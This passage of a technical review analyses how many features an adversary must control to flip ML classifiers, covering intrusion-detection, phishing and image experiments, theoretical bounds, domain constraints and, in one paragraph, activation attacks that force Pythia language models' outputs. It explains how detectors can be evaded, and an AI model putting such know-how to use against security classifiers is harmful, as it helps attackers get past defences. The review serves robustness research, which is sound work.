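Choosing the features is clearly a large advantage. An attacker who could choose freely succeeded almost every time by changing about four columns, while one given five random features, which can cover far more than five columns, usually failed. The two tests are not quite comparable, because they used different networks and the random test used only confidently classified records, which are probably harder to flip than the average detected attack. Adaptive JSMA can also miss a combination that would have worked. Random sets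 of five might therefore succeed more than half the time against a typical detected attack.

Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that tighter restrictions on the attacker "would have little impact". That is fair as long as the attacker keeps at least a dozen features. Below that, restrictions had a substantial effect in their experiment. Cutting the attacker from 12 random features to five made the attack fail more than half the time.

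### What a success rate of 50% can mean

In the journal version, Sheatsley and colleagues also conclude that the network's fragility "is not isolated to a small handful of features". A simple calculation, not in either version of the paper, shows why the average can't establish this.

Suppose that five of the 41 features are decisive and that controlling any one of them is enough to flip the decision. An attacker with k random features then fails only if all k come from the other 36. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k features from n, the success rate is

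1 − C(36, k) / C(41, k).

For k = 5, this is 49.7%, which matches the published result. But other arrangements match it too. Suppose instead that 13 features are useful and the attacker needs any two of them:

| Random features controlled | Any 1 of 5 key features is enough | Any 2 of 13 useful features are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 51.4% |
| 12 | 84.2% | 96.1% |
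| 20 | 97.3% | over 99.9% |

At five features, the two cases are almost indistinguishable, but they call for different defences. In the first, the defender can stop the attack by protecting five features from the attacker. In the second, protecting five would still leave at least eight useful features, and the defender would have to protect 12 of the 13. A decline that begins at about 12 perhaps fits the second column of percentages slightly better, but both models are too crude to settle the matter.

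The average also combines records that are easy to attack with records that are hard to attack. If controlling any five features let the attacker change the decision on half the records, but no five features were enough for the other half, the average would again be 50%, even though no feature mattered more than another.

At least five features must be involved in the successful attacks. If every success needed at least one of the same four features, random sets of five could succeed at most 41.8% of the time, less than the observed rate. The network's sensitivity to the IRC and accessed-files features can't fully explain the result either. Only 23% of random sets of five include at least one of those two features. Even if all those sets worked on every record, about half of the successes would have to come from sets with neither.

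Both arguments assume that the attack did not change the frozen features, which is uncertain. The routine that enforces the traffic rules can switch the protocol and clear other columns on its own. The paper explains that the attack could not select frozen features, but not whether this routine could still change them. If it could, some attackers given five features changed more than five.

Sheatsley and colleagues published only the averages, but their experiment must have produced results for each set, and those would settle much of this. Among 1,500 random sets of five, any given feature appears in about 183. Comparing the success rate of those sets with that of the rest would show how much the feature matters. If any one of five key features were enough, sets with a particular key feature would always succeed, and sets without it would succeed 43% of the time. If the attacker needed any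 two of 13 useful features, sets with a particular useful feature would succeed 78% of the time, and sets without it 48%.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) made a more direct measurement in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. They searched for the lowest-cost way to get a phishing site past a detector with 30 features, and recorded which features each solution changed. Across four types of model, the three most frequently changed features accounted for 82% to 96% of all changes. The researchers set the costs themselves and made some features much less costly to change than others, which helps to concentrate the attacks. Still, an average over random sets of features would not have revealed that concentration.

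Sheatsley and colleagues also suggest that reducing the number of features may not help a defender. Their random test doesn't show this, but it may be true. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) compares malware detectors that use all their features with versions that use only 500. The attack evaded both smaller detectors 100% of the time, and the full ones 98.6% and 99.5% of the time. However, the smaller detectors kept the features most strongly associated with the class, which may well be the ones the attack exploits.

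### Limits of the experiment

In its introduction, the paper mentions success rates of about 50% in the "studied constrained domains", but it describes the random test only for NSL-KDD. The researchers ran the other attacks on both NSL-KDD and a newer dataset, UNSW-NB15. The 50% figure therefore comes from an attacker who knew everything about one small network trained on very old traffic.

The random sets are also a poor match for what real attackers control. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, lists practical requirements for such attacks, including leaving alone any feature the attacker can't change. Freezing features at random doesn't ensure this, because it may freeze the number of bytes the attacker sends while letting the attacker change the number the victim sends back.

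Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, sorted the 41 features by who determines them. Li counted 20 that the sender sets directly, nine that the sender can influence through sustained behaviour, and 12 that the sender cannot control. By that count, only 2% of random sets of five contain only features that the sender sets directly. Most of the sets in the experiment therefore included at least one feature that would be hard or impossible for an attacker to control in practice, and left out most of the 20 that would be easy to control.

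Li's own attacker could change all 20 of those features but had no access to the target model. He crafted the changes on a substitute set of decision trees, then tried the altered records on several other models. On NSL-KDD, his gradient-based attack succeeded 29% of the time on average against language models that read each connection as text, 32% against another tree-based model and 1% against a neural network. He attributes the 1% to poor transfer from trees to neural networks, not to any special resistance. These rates are far below the near-perfect results of Adaptive JSMA, which suggests that knowledge of the model can matter as much as the number of features the attacker controls. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to separate the effects.

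One of those differences is the size of the changes. Sheatsley and colleagues counted changed features and put no separate limit on how much each could change, while Li capped each change at between 1% and 50% of the feature's range. Averaged over his two conventional models, the success rate rose from 9% with the tightest cap to 22% with the loosest. For the language models, it rose only from 27% to 29%.

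Neither study sent altered traffic over a network. Both changed the table of features that a monitoring program computes from traffic, and an attacker would still have to produce traffic that yields those numbers. Merzouk (2024) argues that adversarial examples are a concrete threat to intrusion detection only if someone can carry them out in real networks. In the journal version of their paper, Sheatsley and colleagues call constructing such traffic by hand intractable. They suggest using the commercial traffic generator that produced the attacks in UNSW-NB15, but did not try it. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, also find it unclear how Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the traffic rules and validated the altered records. The published algorithm partly explains how the rules were enforced. On validation,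 Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether the attacks still worked, partly because modern hardware and software would behave differently from the systems behind NSL-KDD.

No one appears to have published a replication of the random test between 2021 and 2026. Later work on network traffic mostly lets the attack choose its features or, like Li's, fixes them in advance. For example, *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* (2023) reports that changing two features was enough to disguise denial-of-service traffic on a car's internal network, but the attack chose which two. The closest later test with random subsets, *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), uses images, not network traffic.

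## How success grows with the share of the input controlled

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues varied both the share of an image's values that the attacker controls and the size of the change the attacker may make. They found that an attacker who controls a smaller share can compensate with larger changes, and that how much larger they must be is predictable. The relationship follows from a short calculation for a linear classifier.

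### The rate of exchange

A linear classifier with n features computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c.

Suppose the attacker controls a set D of d features and may change them by δ, as long as the Lp size of the change is at most e:

(Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p) ≤ e.

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 and L2 distances, and letting p grow without limit gives L∞. By a standard result called Hölder's inequality, the furthest the attacker can move the score is

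e · (Σ_{i in D} |w_i|^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The formula is easy to check for L∞, where q is 1. The attacker moves each controlled feature by e in whichever direction helps, so the score changes by e times the sum of the absolute values of their weights. The attack succeeds if this change is at least as large as the margin.

Now let chance pick the d features. Each feature has a probability of d/n of being in D, so the sum over D is on average d/n times the sum over all n features. After taking the root, the attacker can move the score by about

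e · (d/n)^(1/q) · (Σ_{all i} |w_i|^q)^(1/q).

The last factor depends only on the classifier. The attacker's success therefore depends on e and d only through the product e(d/n)^(1/q).

An attacker who controls 10% of the features under an L∞ limit has to change each one ten times as much to succeed as often as with all of them. Under an L2 limit, the total change only has to be √10, or about 3.2, times larger. With 1% of the features, the factors are 100 and 10. The factors are smaller under L2 because the attacker can put the whole permitted change into the features they still control, whereas L∞ limits each feature separately, so the change allowed on one feature can't be moved to another.

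The calculation replaces a random sum with its average, which works well if there are many features of similar weight. It works less well for the toy classifier, because one feature has 5/12 of the total weight and success depends heavily on whether the attacker controls it. The weights add up to 12, so k random features can reduce the margin of 6.5 by 2k on average. The calculation therefore predicts that an attacker with three features always fails and one with four always succeeds, but the true success rates are 50% and 67%.

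The rule also gives a rough estimate of how many values an attacker must control when the size of each change is unlimited. If values run from 0 to 1, this means an L∞ limit of 1. If a linear classifier of ImageNet photographs changes its decision when every value changes by 1/255, then changing a random 1/255 of the values (about 590 of 150,528) across their full range should have the same effect. A real attacker would need to control more values, because a pixel that is already bright can't get much brighter. In a neural network, the linear approximation also gets worse as the changes get larger.

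### Tests on three image networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on a small network for MNIST, a larger one for CIFAR-10, and the ResNet50 network for ImageNet. For each image, they picked a new random set of input values, ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent to change only those values, and checked whether the network misclassified the image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they combined 32 set sizes with 32 limits on the size of the change and used every validation image. On ImageNet, they used eight of each and 10,000 images.

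This gave a curve of success against e for each set size, and smaller sets needed a larger e to reach the same success rate. When the researchers plotted success against e(d/n) for L∞, or e√(d/n) for L2, the curves nearly coincided on all three datasets. The success rates include images that the networks misclassified before the attack (about 1% on MNIST, 8% on CIFAR-10 and 27% on ImageNet), so the curves can't fall below those levels.

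They also report that success drops significantly only when the attacker controls less than about 10% of the values. This figure is specific to the limits they tested. By their rule, success under an L∞ limit depends on e(d/n), so doubling e would halve the share at which success starts to drop. In the intrusion-detection experiment, success began to fall at about 12 of 41 features, or 29%.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that a defender who expects an attacker to control 50 of 500 input dimensions could measure how often attacks succeed with full control, then use the rule to extrapolate to 50. The estimate is an average over random sets of dimensions, so an attacker who controls the 50 most useful ones will do better.

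The rule fails for L1, where 1/q is zero and the formula implies that the share controlled makes no difference. Against a linear classifier, an attacker with an L1 budget does best by using all of it on the controlled feature with the largest weight. The attack's effect therefore depends on the largest weight in the controlled set, which averaging a sum does not determine.

As a substitute, the researchers estimated how much smaller the largest weight in a random subset tends to be than the largest weight overall, assuming normally distributed weights. For the 784 pixels of MNIST, their formula puts the subset's largest weight at 77% of the overall maximum if the attacker controls 10% of the pixels, and at 48% if the attacker controls 1%. The attacker would need 1.3 or 2.1 times the budget, respectively, a much smaller increase than under L2 or L∞. On MNIST, this correction worked reasonably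 well for the smallest sets of pixels but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success sometimes fell as the budget grew. A larger budget can't make the best attack weaker, so the search for attacks was probably failing.

### Random directions and well-chosen ones

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had derived the L2 version seven years earlier. They asked how large a change the attacker needs, not how often an attack succeeds. Their attacker can only combine m random directions, each of which alters every pixel. In an input space of n dimensions, the smallest change that flips the decision is about √(n/m) times as large as it would be without that restriction.

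The theory predicts that an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as large as one who controls all of them. In tests on four networks, with 1,000 images for each, the average change was between 10.4 and 11 times as large. Individual images varied most on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 3.4, presumably because 1% of its dimensions is only about eight directions.

For neural networks, the proof requires a nearly flat boundary between each pair of classes. The boundary must be flatter when the attacker has fewer directions to work with, because the attacker then has to move the input further to reach it. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices instead, and the boundaries in them looked almost straight.

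Random directions give more predictable results than random features. In the toy classifier, the squares of the weights add up to 38. Three random directions capture half of that total on average. If the classifier had thousands of features instead of six, half as many random directions as features would almost always capture close to half. Three random features capture at least 71% if they include feature 1 and at most 29% if they don't, so no set of three comes close to half. A classifier that relies on a few features can therefore follow the square-root rule for random directions but not for random features. Godfrey and colleagues tried both on MNIST with an L2 limit and got similar results, which suggests that the network's sensitivity was spread over many pixels.

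Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, use a measure, α, that also works for directions someone has chosen. It is the length of the projection of the gradient at an input, scaled to length 1, onto the directions available to the attacker. An α of 1 means the attacker can follow the gradient exactly, while an α of 0 means every available direction is at right angles to the gradient, so small changes achieve almost nothing. The score divided by the gradient's original length estimates the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Roughly speaking, their theorems guarantee that an attacker with an L2 budget of e can change the classifier's decision on every input whose estimated distance is less than αe, although the exact constants depend on how smooth the network is.

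For random directions, α is close to √(m/n), which gives the same rule as before. When m is 1% of ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the expected value of α is 0.1, and the paper's lemma implies that α is at least 0.09 on all but about 0.1% of inputs.

An attacker can do far better by collecting gradients from many inputs and keeping the directions along which they vary most. If the strengths of those directions, measured by their eigenvalues, add up to 0.9 out of a possible 1, α is at least 0.5 on at least 87% of inputs. This is true however few directions there are, whereas an attacker using random directions would need a quarter as many directions as there are dimensions to reach 0.5. In the experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues, one direction was much stronger than all the others, and pushing inputs along it fooled the classifier on a share of inputs that grew rapidly with the budget.

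The same measure applies to a fixed set of controlled features, where α² is the share of the squared gradient that falls on them. If 1% of the features account for a quarter of the squared gradient, an attacker who controls them can do about as well as one who controls a random 25% of the features.

### What independent features guarantee the attacker

The results so far assume that the classifier behaves almost linearly near each input. Another approach makes no assumption about the classifier but requires the features to be statistically independent. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, apply a theorem about such data to the error region S, which contains all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If P(S) is the probability of a random input falling in S, the share of inputs that are in S or within b changed features of it is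 at least

1 − exp(−b²/n) / P(S).

The attacker may choose different features for each input and set them to any value that can occur.

Coin tosses show why so few changes are enough. Suppose 10,000 fair coins are tossed, and S is the set of sequences with at least 5,117 heads, which come up about 1% of the time. The number of heads has a standard deviation of only 50, because most of the random variation cancels out. About 99% of sequences therefore have at least 4,884 heads, and changing 233 tails to heads brings any of them into S. The formula gives 304, which is close to this. The theorem extends the result to error regions of any shape.

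Suppose that the classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong and the attacker wants to reach an error on 99% of them. The formula then gives b = √(n ln 10,000), rounded up:

| Number of features | Changes that are enough | Share of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 | 49% |
| 784 | 85 | 11% |
| 50,176 | 680 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,035 | 0.3% |

The number of changes needed grows with the square root of the number of features, so the share of features an attacker must control shrinks as inputs get larger. The attacks described earlier needed far fewer changes than the formula gives, about four columns of the intrusion-detection data and 50 pixels on ImageNet. This is consistent with the formula, which covers every possible classifier, including ones much more robust than the networks people train.

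Making a classifier more accurate does little to protect it. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, raises the number of features an attacker must control from 85 to 121 out of 784.

In this theorem, Mahloujifar and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier's label for the altered input differs from that input's own correct label. This is not quite the same as changing the classifier's decision. If 85 changed pixels turn a 3 into a real 8 and the classifier still labels it a 3, the attack counts as successful even though the decision stayed the same.

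For a flipping set, S should instead contain every input that the classifier puts in another class. If S contains half of all inputs, then 99% of inputs are either already in S or can be moved into it by changing at most 65 of their 784 features. The attacker can therefore flip 98% of the inputs that start outside S.

### Finding the changes

The theorem proves that suitable changes exist, but finding them could in principle take longer than any attacker has. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) that a defender can't count on this difficulty if the features are independent. Their attack runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It makes on the order of √n changes, provided the error rate doesn't shrink as n grows. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals,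 but it must be able to look up correct labels and draw fresh samples from the data distribution.

That result didn't cover error rates below about 1/√n. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, covered lower rates with an algorithm called MUCIO. It goes through the features in order and estimates how likely the input is to end up in the error region, given the values so far and random values for the rest. If changing the current feature would raise that probability by a large enough factor, MUCIO changes it. The algorithm works for error rates as low as 1/n, or any other fixed power of 1/n, and the number of changes matches the existence theorem up to a constant factor. That factor could be larger than one, so the figures in the table don't carry over exactly.

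Etesami and colleagues also cover the case where changing some features counts more than changing others. They prove that an efficient attack must test some inputs far from the original to find one nearby. Testing only small variations would take exponentially long in the worst case.

### When the features depend on each other

However, real features are almost never independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a connection that sends more packets usually sends more bytes.

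Etesami and colleagues extend their result to features that appear one after another, each depending on the ones before it. In this version, changing one feature also affects the later ones. The number b counts only the attacker's deliberate changes, so many other features may also differ from the original. This might describe someone who interferes with a network session while it is running, but not someone who edits a finished photograph.

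Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow any kind of dependence between pixels but pay for it elsewhere. They compare the images in a class with uniform random noise. Let U be the highest probability density of the class, on a scale where uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to that class, a random image from it is either misclassified already or can be flipped by changing at most b pixels, with a probability of at least

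1 − 2U exp(−b²/n).

For uniform noise, U is 1, and 65 changes out of 784 are again enough for 99%. But U grows very fast as the data become less like noise. If the pixels are independent and uniform but each uses only half of its range, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula guarantees nothing until the attacker can change 654 pixels, or 83% of the image. If each pixel uses only a third of its range, the formula guarantees nothing even for an attacker who can change every pixel. Real digits, whose border pixels are almost always black, are further from noise than either of these examples.

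*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that natural images may be a tiny fraction of all the inputs that a network assigns to their class. If they all lie in the middle of that region, far from its boundary, a theorem about typical points in the region does not apply to them. The factor U accounts for this possibility, but it also makes the guarantee empty for most real data.

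Shafahi and colleagues use enlarged digits to show that more features need not make a classifier easier to attack. Each MNIST pixel becomes a block of nine identical pixels, which raises the number of features from 784 to 7,056. A classifier can use the median of each block, so an attacker has to change at least five of the nine copies to alter one original pixel. The attacker therefore needs at least five times as many changes as before, whereas the formula for independent features would give three times as many.

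For L2, Shafahi and colleagues prove that enlarging the digits does not change the best achievable robustness, provided the size of the attacker's change is scaled to match. In their experiments, ordinary networks did become easier to attack as the digits got larger, so the cause must be the training. Networks trained on adversarial examples behaved as the theorem predicts. A network for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, was much easier to attack than one for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

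These theorems show that high accuracy alone can't protect a classifier whose features vary independently, but they don't give a number of features that is sure to be enough for an attacker on real data.

### Where robust classification is possible

Even when its n features are independent, a classifier can resist an attacker who changes far fewer than √n of them. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, prove this for a simple kind of data. Their main example has two equally common classes. Each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1/√n in one class and −1/√n in the other. A single feature reveals almost nothing about the class. Without an attack, though, the best classifier adds up all the features and is wrong only 15.9% of the time.

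The attacker may set k features to any value. Against a linear classifier, one feature is enough, because a sufficiently extreme value outweighs all the others. The toy classifier avoids this only because its features must stay between 0 and 1.

Delgosha and colleagues therefore truncate the sum. Their classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. This removes any extreme values the attacker uses, and moderate ones can't shift the total by much.

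As n grows, an attacker whose budget is well below √n has no effect on this classifier's error rate. Above a budget of about √n log n, no classifier can do better than guessing. The attacker achieves this by comparing how likely each value is under the two classes and replacing just enough values to make the distributions identical. With 10,000 features, the formula for this attack implies that each value has about a 0.8% chance of being replaced. This amounts to about 80 changes on average, after which the input contains no information about its class.

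This fits the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, which applies within each class because the features are independent there. The theorem guarantees that, for at least one of the two classes, 254 changes are enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs. Both results imply that a defender can withstand at most around √n changes on this kind of data.

However, the guarantee for the defender is much weaker at realistic sizes. With a million features, the proven limit on the error rate stays below 50% only if the attacker changes at most five features, while the attack that erases all information needs to change about 800. The truncated classifier probably does much better than the proof guarantees, but the theorem doesn't settle what happens between five and 800 changed features.

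A second example shows that a classifier may have to ignore its best feature to become more robust. Delgosha and colleagues raise the mean of one feature to n^(−1/3), which is ten times that of an ordinary feature if n is a million. Leaving aside smaller factors, a classifier that uses this feature can withstand roughly n^(1/3) changes, or 100, while one that ignores it can withstand roughly √n, or 1,000. Ignoring it barely reduces accuracy here because the other features contain almost all the information. In other versions of the model, the useful information is concentrated in fewer features, and the classifier has to become less accurate to become more robust.

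*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends this approach to noise that isn't normally distributed. It proves that truncation is still asymptotically optimal and again finds a sharp transition as the attacker's budget grows. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with training on adversarial examples and proves that the combination is nearly optimal for normally distributed data, even if some features are noisier than others.

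### A counterpart in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called activations. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed the activations of the first few tokens in a prompt to force the model to continue with an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence he could force half the time was about κfa/m tokens, where a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each token's activations they can change, m is the number of prompts on which the same change has to work, and κ is a constant for each model. Across five Pythia models, all very small by current standards, κ ranged from 24 to 128, and the attacker had to control between 15 and 24 activations to force one output token. In one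 model with 2,048 activations per token, controlling a random eighth of a single input token's activations was enough to force about 16 output tokens. Replacing the input tokens themselves was far less effective. In the smallest model, forcing one output token required replacing about eight input tokens. The activation attack is mainly a concern for systems that feed outside material to the model directly as activations, as some do with images or retrieved documents.

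## Correlated features and the rules of a domain

Features in real data depend on each other in two ways. Some are merely correlated, like the packet and byte counts of a network connection. Others obey strict rules: for example, only TCP connections carry TCP flags. Both kinds of dependence affect how many features an attacker has to control and can help either the attacker or the defender.

### How a correlation can help the attacker

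Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and two features each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Feature 1 averages 0 in class A and 1 in class B. Feature 2 averages 0 in both classes, so its value alone doesn't help identify the class.

If the features are independent, the best classifier gives feature 2 a weight of zero and checks whether feature 1 is above 0.5, so an attacker who controls only feature 2 can't change any decision.

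Now suppose that the features have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The most accurate classifier is still linear. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ times the difference between the class averages:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A) = (1, −0.9) / 0.19 ≈ (5.26, −4.74).

Feature 2 now has nearly as much weight as feature 1. It works like a second microphone that picks up only background noise. Most of the random variation in feature 1 also appears in feature 2, so subtracting 0.9 times feature 2 removes most of that variation and cuts the classifier's error rate from 31% to 13%.

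The correlation also gives the attacker a second way to change the decision. A typical input from class B, with feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at 0, has a margin of 2.63. Lowering feature 1 by 0.5 brings the margin to zero, but so does raising feature 2 by 0.56. When the features were independent, feature 1 was the only flipping set of one feature. With the correlation, each feature is a flipping set by itself, so an attacker who controls one of the two at random always succeeds instead of half the time. The weight on feature 2 isn't a training error, since removing it would bring the error rate back up to 31%.

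By contrast, when several features repeat the same information about the class, the redundancy can help a defender prove that changing a few features won't alter a decision.

### How a correlation can expose the attacker

Correlation also makes some altered inputs look strange. A common way to measure this is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which compares a change δ with the way the data normally vary:

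δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

With a correlation of 0.9, moving one feature by 2 while the other stays put gives a distance of 21. Moving both by 2 in the same direction gives only 4.2. About one genuine input in 37,000 has a distance of at least 21 from its class average, while about one in eight has a distance of at least 4.2. If the features were independent, the distances would be 4 and 8, and moving one feature would be less conspicuous than moving both.

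Whether this catches an attacker depends on how far they have to move the input. In the example above, raising feature 2 by 0.56 gives a distance of only 1.6, and 44% of the genuine inputs in class B are further than that from the class's average. The two classes overlap so much that an input can cross the boundary without looking unusual in either.

Suppose instead that the class averages of feature 1 differ by 4. The attacker can then reach the boundary by lowering feature 1 by 2, which gives a distance of 21, the smallest possible. Lowering both features by 2 would be hard to notice, but it removes only a tenth of the margin. If the features were independent, the smallest distance would be 4. So this kind of correlation helps the defender when the classes are far apart, as long as the system also checks for unusual combinations.

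### Rules that valid inputs obey

A correlation makes some combinations of values rare, while a domain constraint forbids some outright. Dyrmishi and colleagues divide the constraints on tabular data into three types. Mutability constraints cover features that nobody can change, such as a blood group. Structural constraints cover the values a single feature can take, so an age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120. Dependencies link features. For example, total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. If an input breaks any of these rules, a system can reject it without running the classifier.

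Dependencies can raise or lower the number of features an attacker needs to control. In the toy classifier from the background section, the smallest flipping set for the all-ones input contains features 1 and 2. If a rule prevents these two from both being 0, the attacker has to combine feature 1 with two of the small features, so the minimum rises to three. If a rule instead forces feature 2 to be 0 whenever feature 1 is, the attacker only has to change feature 1, although two features still differ from the original input.

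In network data, changing one feature can force changes to many others. In the 2020 attack by Sheatsley and colleagues, a change of service also forced a switch of protocol and cleared other fields. By their count, 112 columns of the intrusion-detection data can occur with TCP, 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP, a protocol for error and status messages. An attacker can therefore use relatively few columns in a UDP connection, but switching it to TCP makes most of them available.

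### Learning the rules from data

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules of a domain from data using an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks.

For example, suppose that the data contain four combinations of service and protocol: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. Each candidate rule requires the protocol to be in one set or the service to be in another. There are 12 candidates, and the four records eliminate ten of them. The two survivors are:

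- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP. This forbids SSH over UDP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS. This forbids NTP over TCP.

The algorithm doesn't need examples of invalid data, which few datasets contain. But it can also forbid valid combinations that happen not to appear in the data.

The researchers can control how strict the rules are by limiting how many values each set may contain. In their example, two features take four values each, and the data contain four of the 16 possible combinations. With sets of up to three values, the learned rules accept only those four combinations, so the algorithm has memorised the data. With sets of one value, the rules accept seven combinations.

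The experiments used sets of one value to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. With this setting, the example with services and protocols would yield no rules, because each candidate rule fails on at least one of the four records. The rules learned in the experiments therefore probably miss many real constraints.

The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features. To keep the number of rules manageable, the researchers cut the intrusion-detection data from 41 features to 11, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They also used a phishing dataset with 10 of its 48 features, on which the classifier was over 94% accurate. The algorithm kept 5,330 of about 10,000 candidate rules for the network data and 1,995 of about 8,400 for the phishing data.

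### Repairing inputs that break the rules

The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes every continuous feature by 0.01 at each step. Up to 82% of the altered inputs it produced broke the learned rules. Only 1.7% of the genuine network test records and 0.45% of the genuine phishing ones broke rules learned from the training data alone.

An attacker could still try to repair an invalid input. Sheatsley and colleagues modeled this with DPLL, a standard method for solving logical formulas. It tries values one at a time and backtracks when they lead to a contradiction. The researchers let it change at most 20% of the features (two on each dataset), choosing those whose current values satisfied the fewest rules.

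Enforcing the rules raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by up to 34 percentage points, with the largest gain on the phishing data. The researchers counted an input as correctly classified if the solver couldn't repair it. About 40% of PGD's phishing inputs fell into this group, so failed repairs may account for most or all of that gain. Counting them this way is fair if the system checks the rules and rejects invalid inputs, but otherwise those inputs still fool the classifier. A solver that could change more than two features might have repaired more of the inputs.

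The researchers also designed an attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection, that changes one feature per step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its inputs broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. The rules were therefore a much smaller obstacle to an attack that changes few features, the kind available to someone with limited control over the input.

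### Why the 2020 experiment found no protection

A year earlier, Sheatsley and colleagues had concluded that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust". Both experiments used the same intrusion-detection data, but they differed in almost every other respect:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 41 | 11 |
| Rules | Which values can occur with each protocol | 5,330 learned rules across all 11 features |
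| Main attack | Changes one feature at a time | Changes all features at once |
| Size of each change | No separate limit | 0.01 per step for continuous features, within the range seen for the class |
| When the attack applies the rules | After every change | Once, at the end |
| What a repair can change | The protocol and the fields that depend on it | Two features |

The 2020 rules were loose because they only linked other features to the protocol. For example, one feature is the share of recent connections that went to the same service, and another is the share that went to different services. The 2020 paper describes them as direct inverses, but none of its rules connect them, so an attack could raise one without lowering the other.

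The choice of features also mattered. The 2020 attack relied heavily on switching to the chat service IRC. This was not possible in 2021 because the 11 features kept include neither the service nor the protocol.

The 2021 attacks also had tighter limits on feature values. If the denial-of-service records in the data all had packet rates between 0.75 and 1, for example, an altered denial-of-service record had to stay in that range. The limits were meant to keep the denial-of-service attack working, but staying within a previously seen range doesn't guarantee that.

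Finally, the 2020 attack selected each change after applying the earlier corrections, while PGD applied the learned rules only at the end. Sheatsley and colleagues had tried enforcing the rules throughout the 2021 attacks, but found that this sometimes trapped the search in small "archipelagos" of valid inputs around the starting point.

The two results are therefore compatible. Loose rules did little to stop an attack that followed them as it ran. PGD ignored the rules, and stricter ones invalidated much of its output. Neither experiment tested strict rules against an attack that accounts for them from the start.

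### Attacks that take the rules into account

In 2024, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, built such an attack. They write the rules by hand, as comparisons joined by "and" or "or", and turn each one into a penalty that measures how far an input is from obeying it. In their loan data, for instance, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The penalty is

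min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

A 40-month loan for someone with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. A valid application has a penalty of zero. The attack uses gradient steps to push the input towards both a wrong decision and a low penalty.

Gradient steps rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so when a rule defines one feature as a formula of others, the attack also recalculates that feature after each step. This repair lowered one loan model's accuracy under the gradient attack from 30% to 6%.

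When the gradient attack failed on an input, the researchers ran a slower genetic search. They tested this combination on five types of neural network for each of four datasets. They attacked only inputs from the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic, and limited the L2 size of the change to 0.5.

| Data | Features | Rules linking features | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack |
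|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5% to 94.4% | 8.9% to 58.0% |
| Loans | 28 | 10 | 66.4% to 69.5% | 0% to 53.6% |
| Intensive-care patients | 186 | 30 | 72.3% to 79.7% | 5.3% to 63.8% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1% to 97.8% | 0% to 95.3% |

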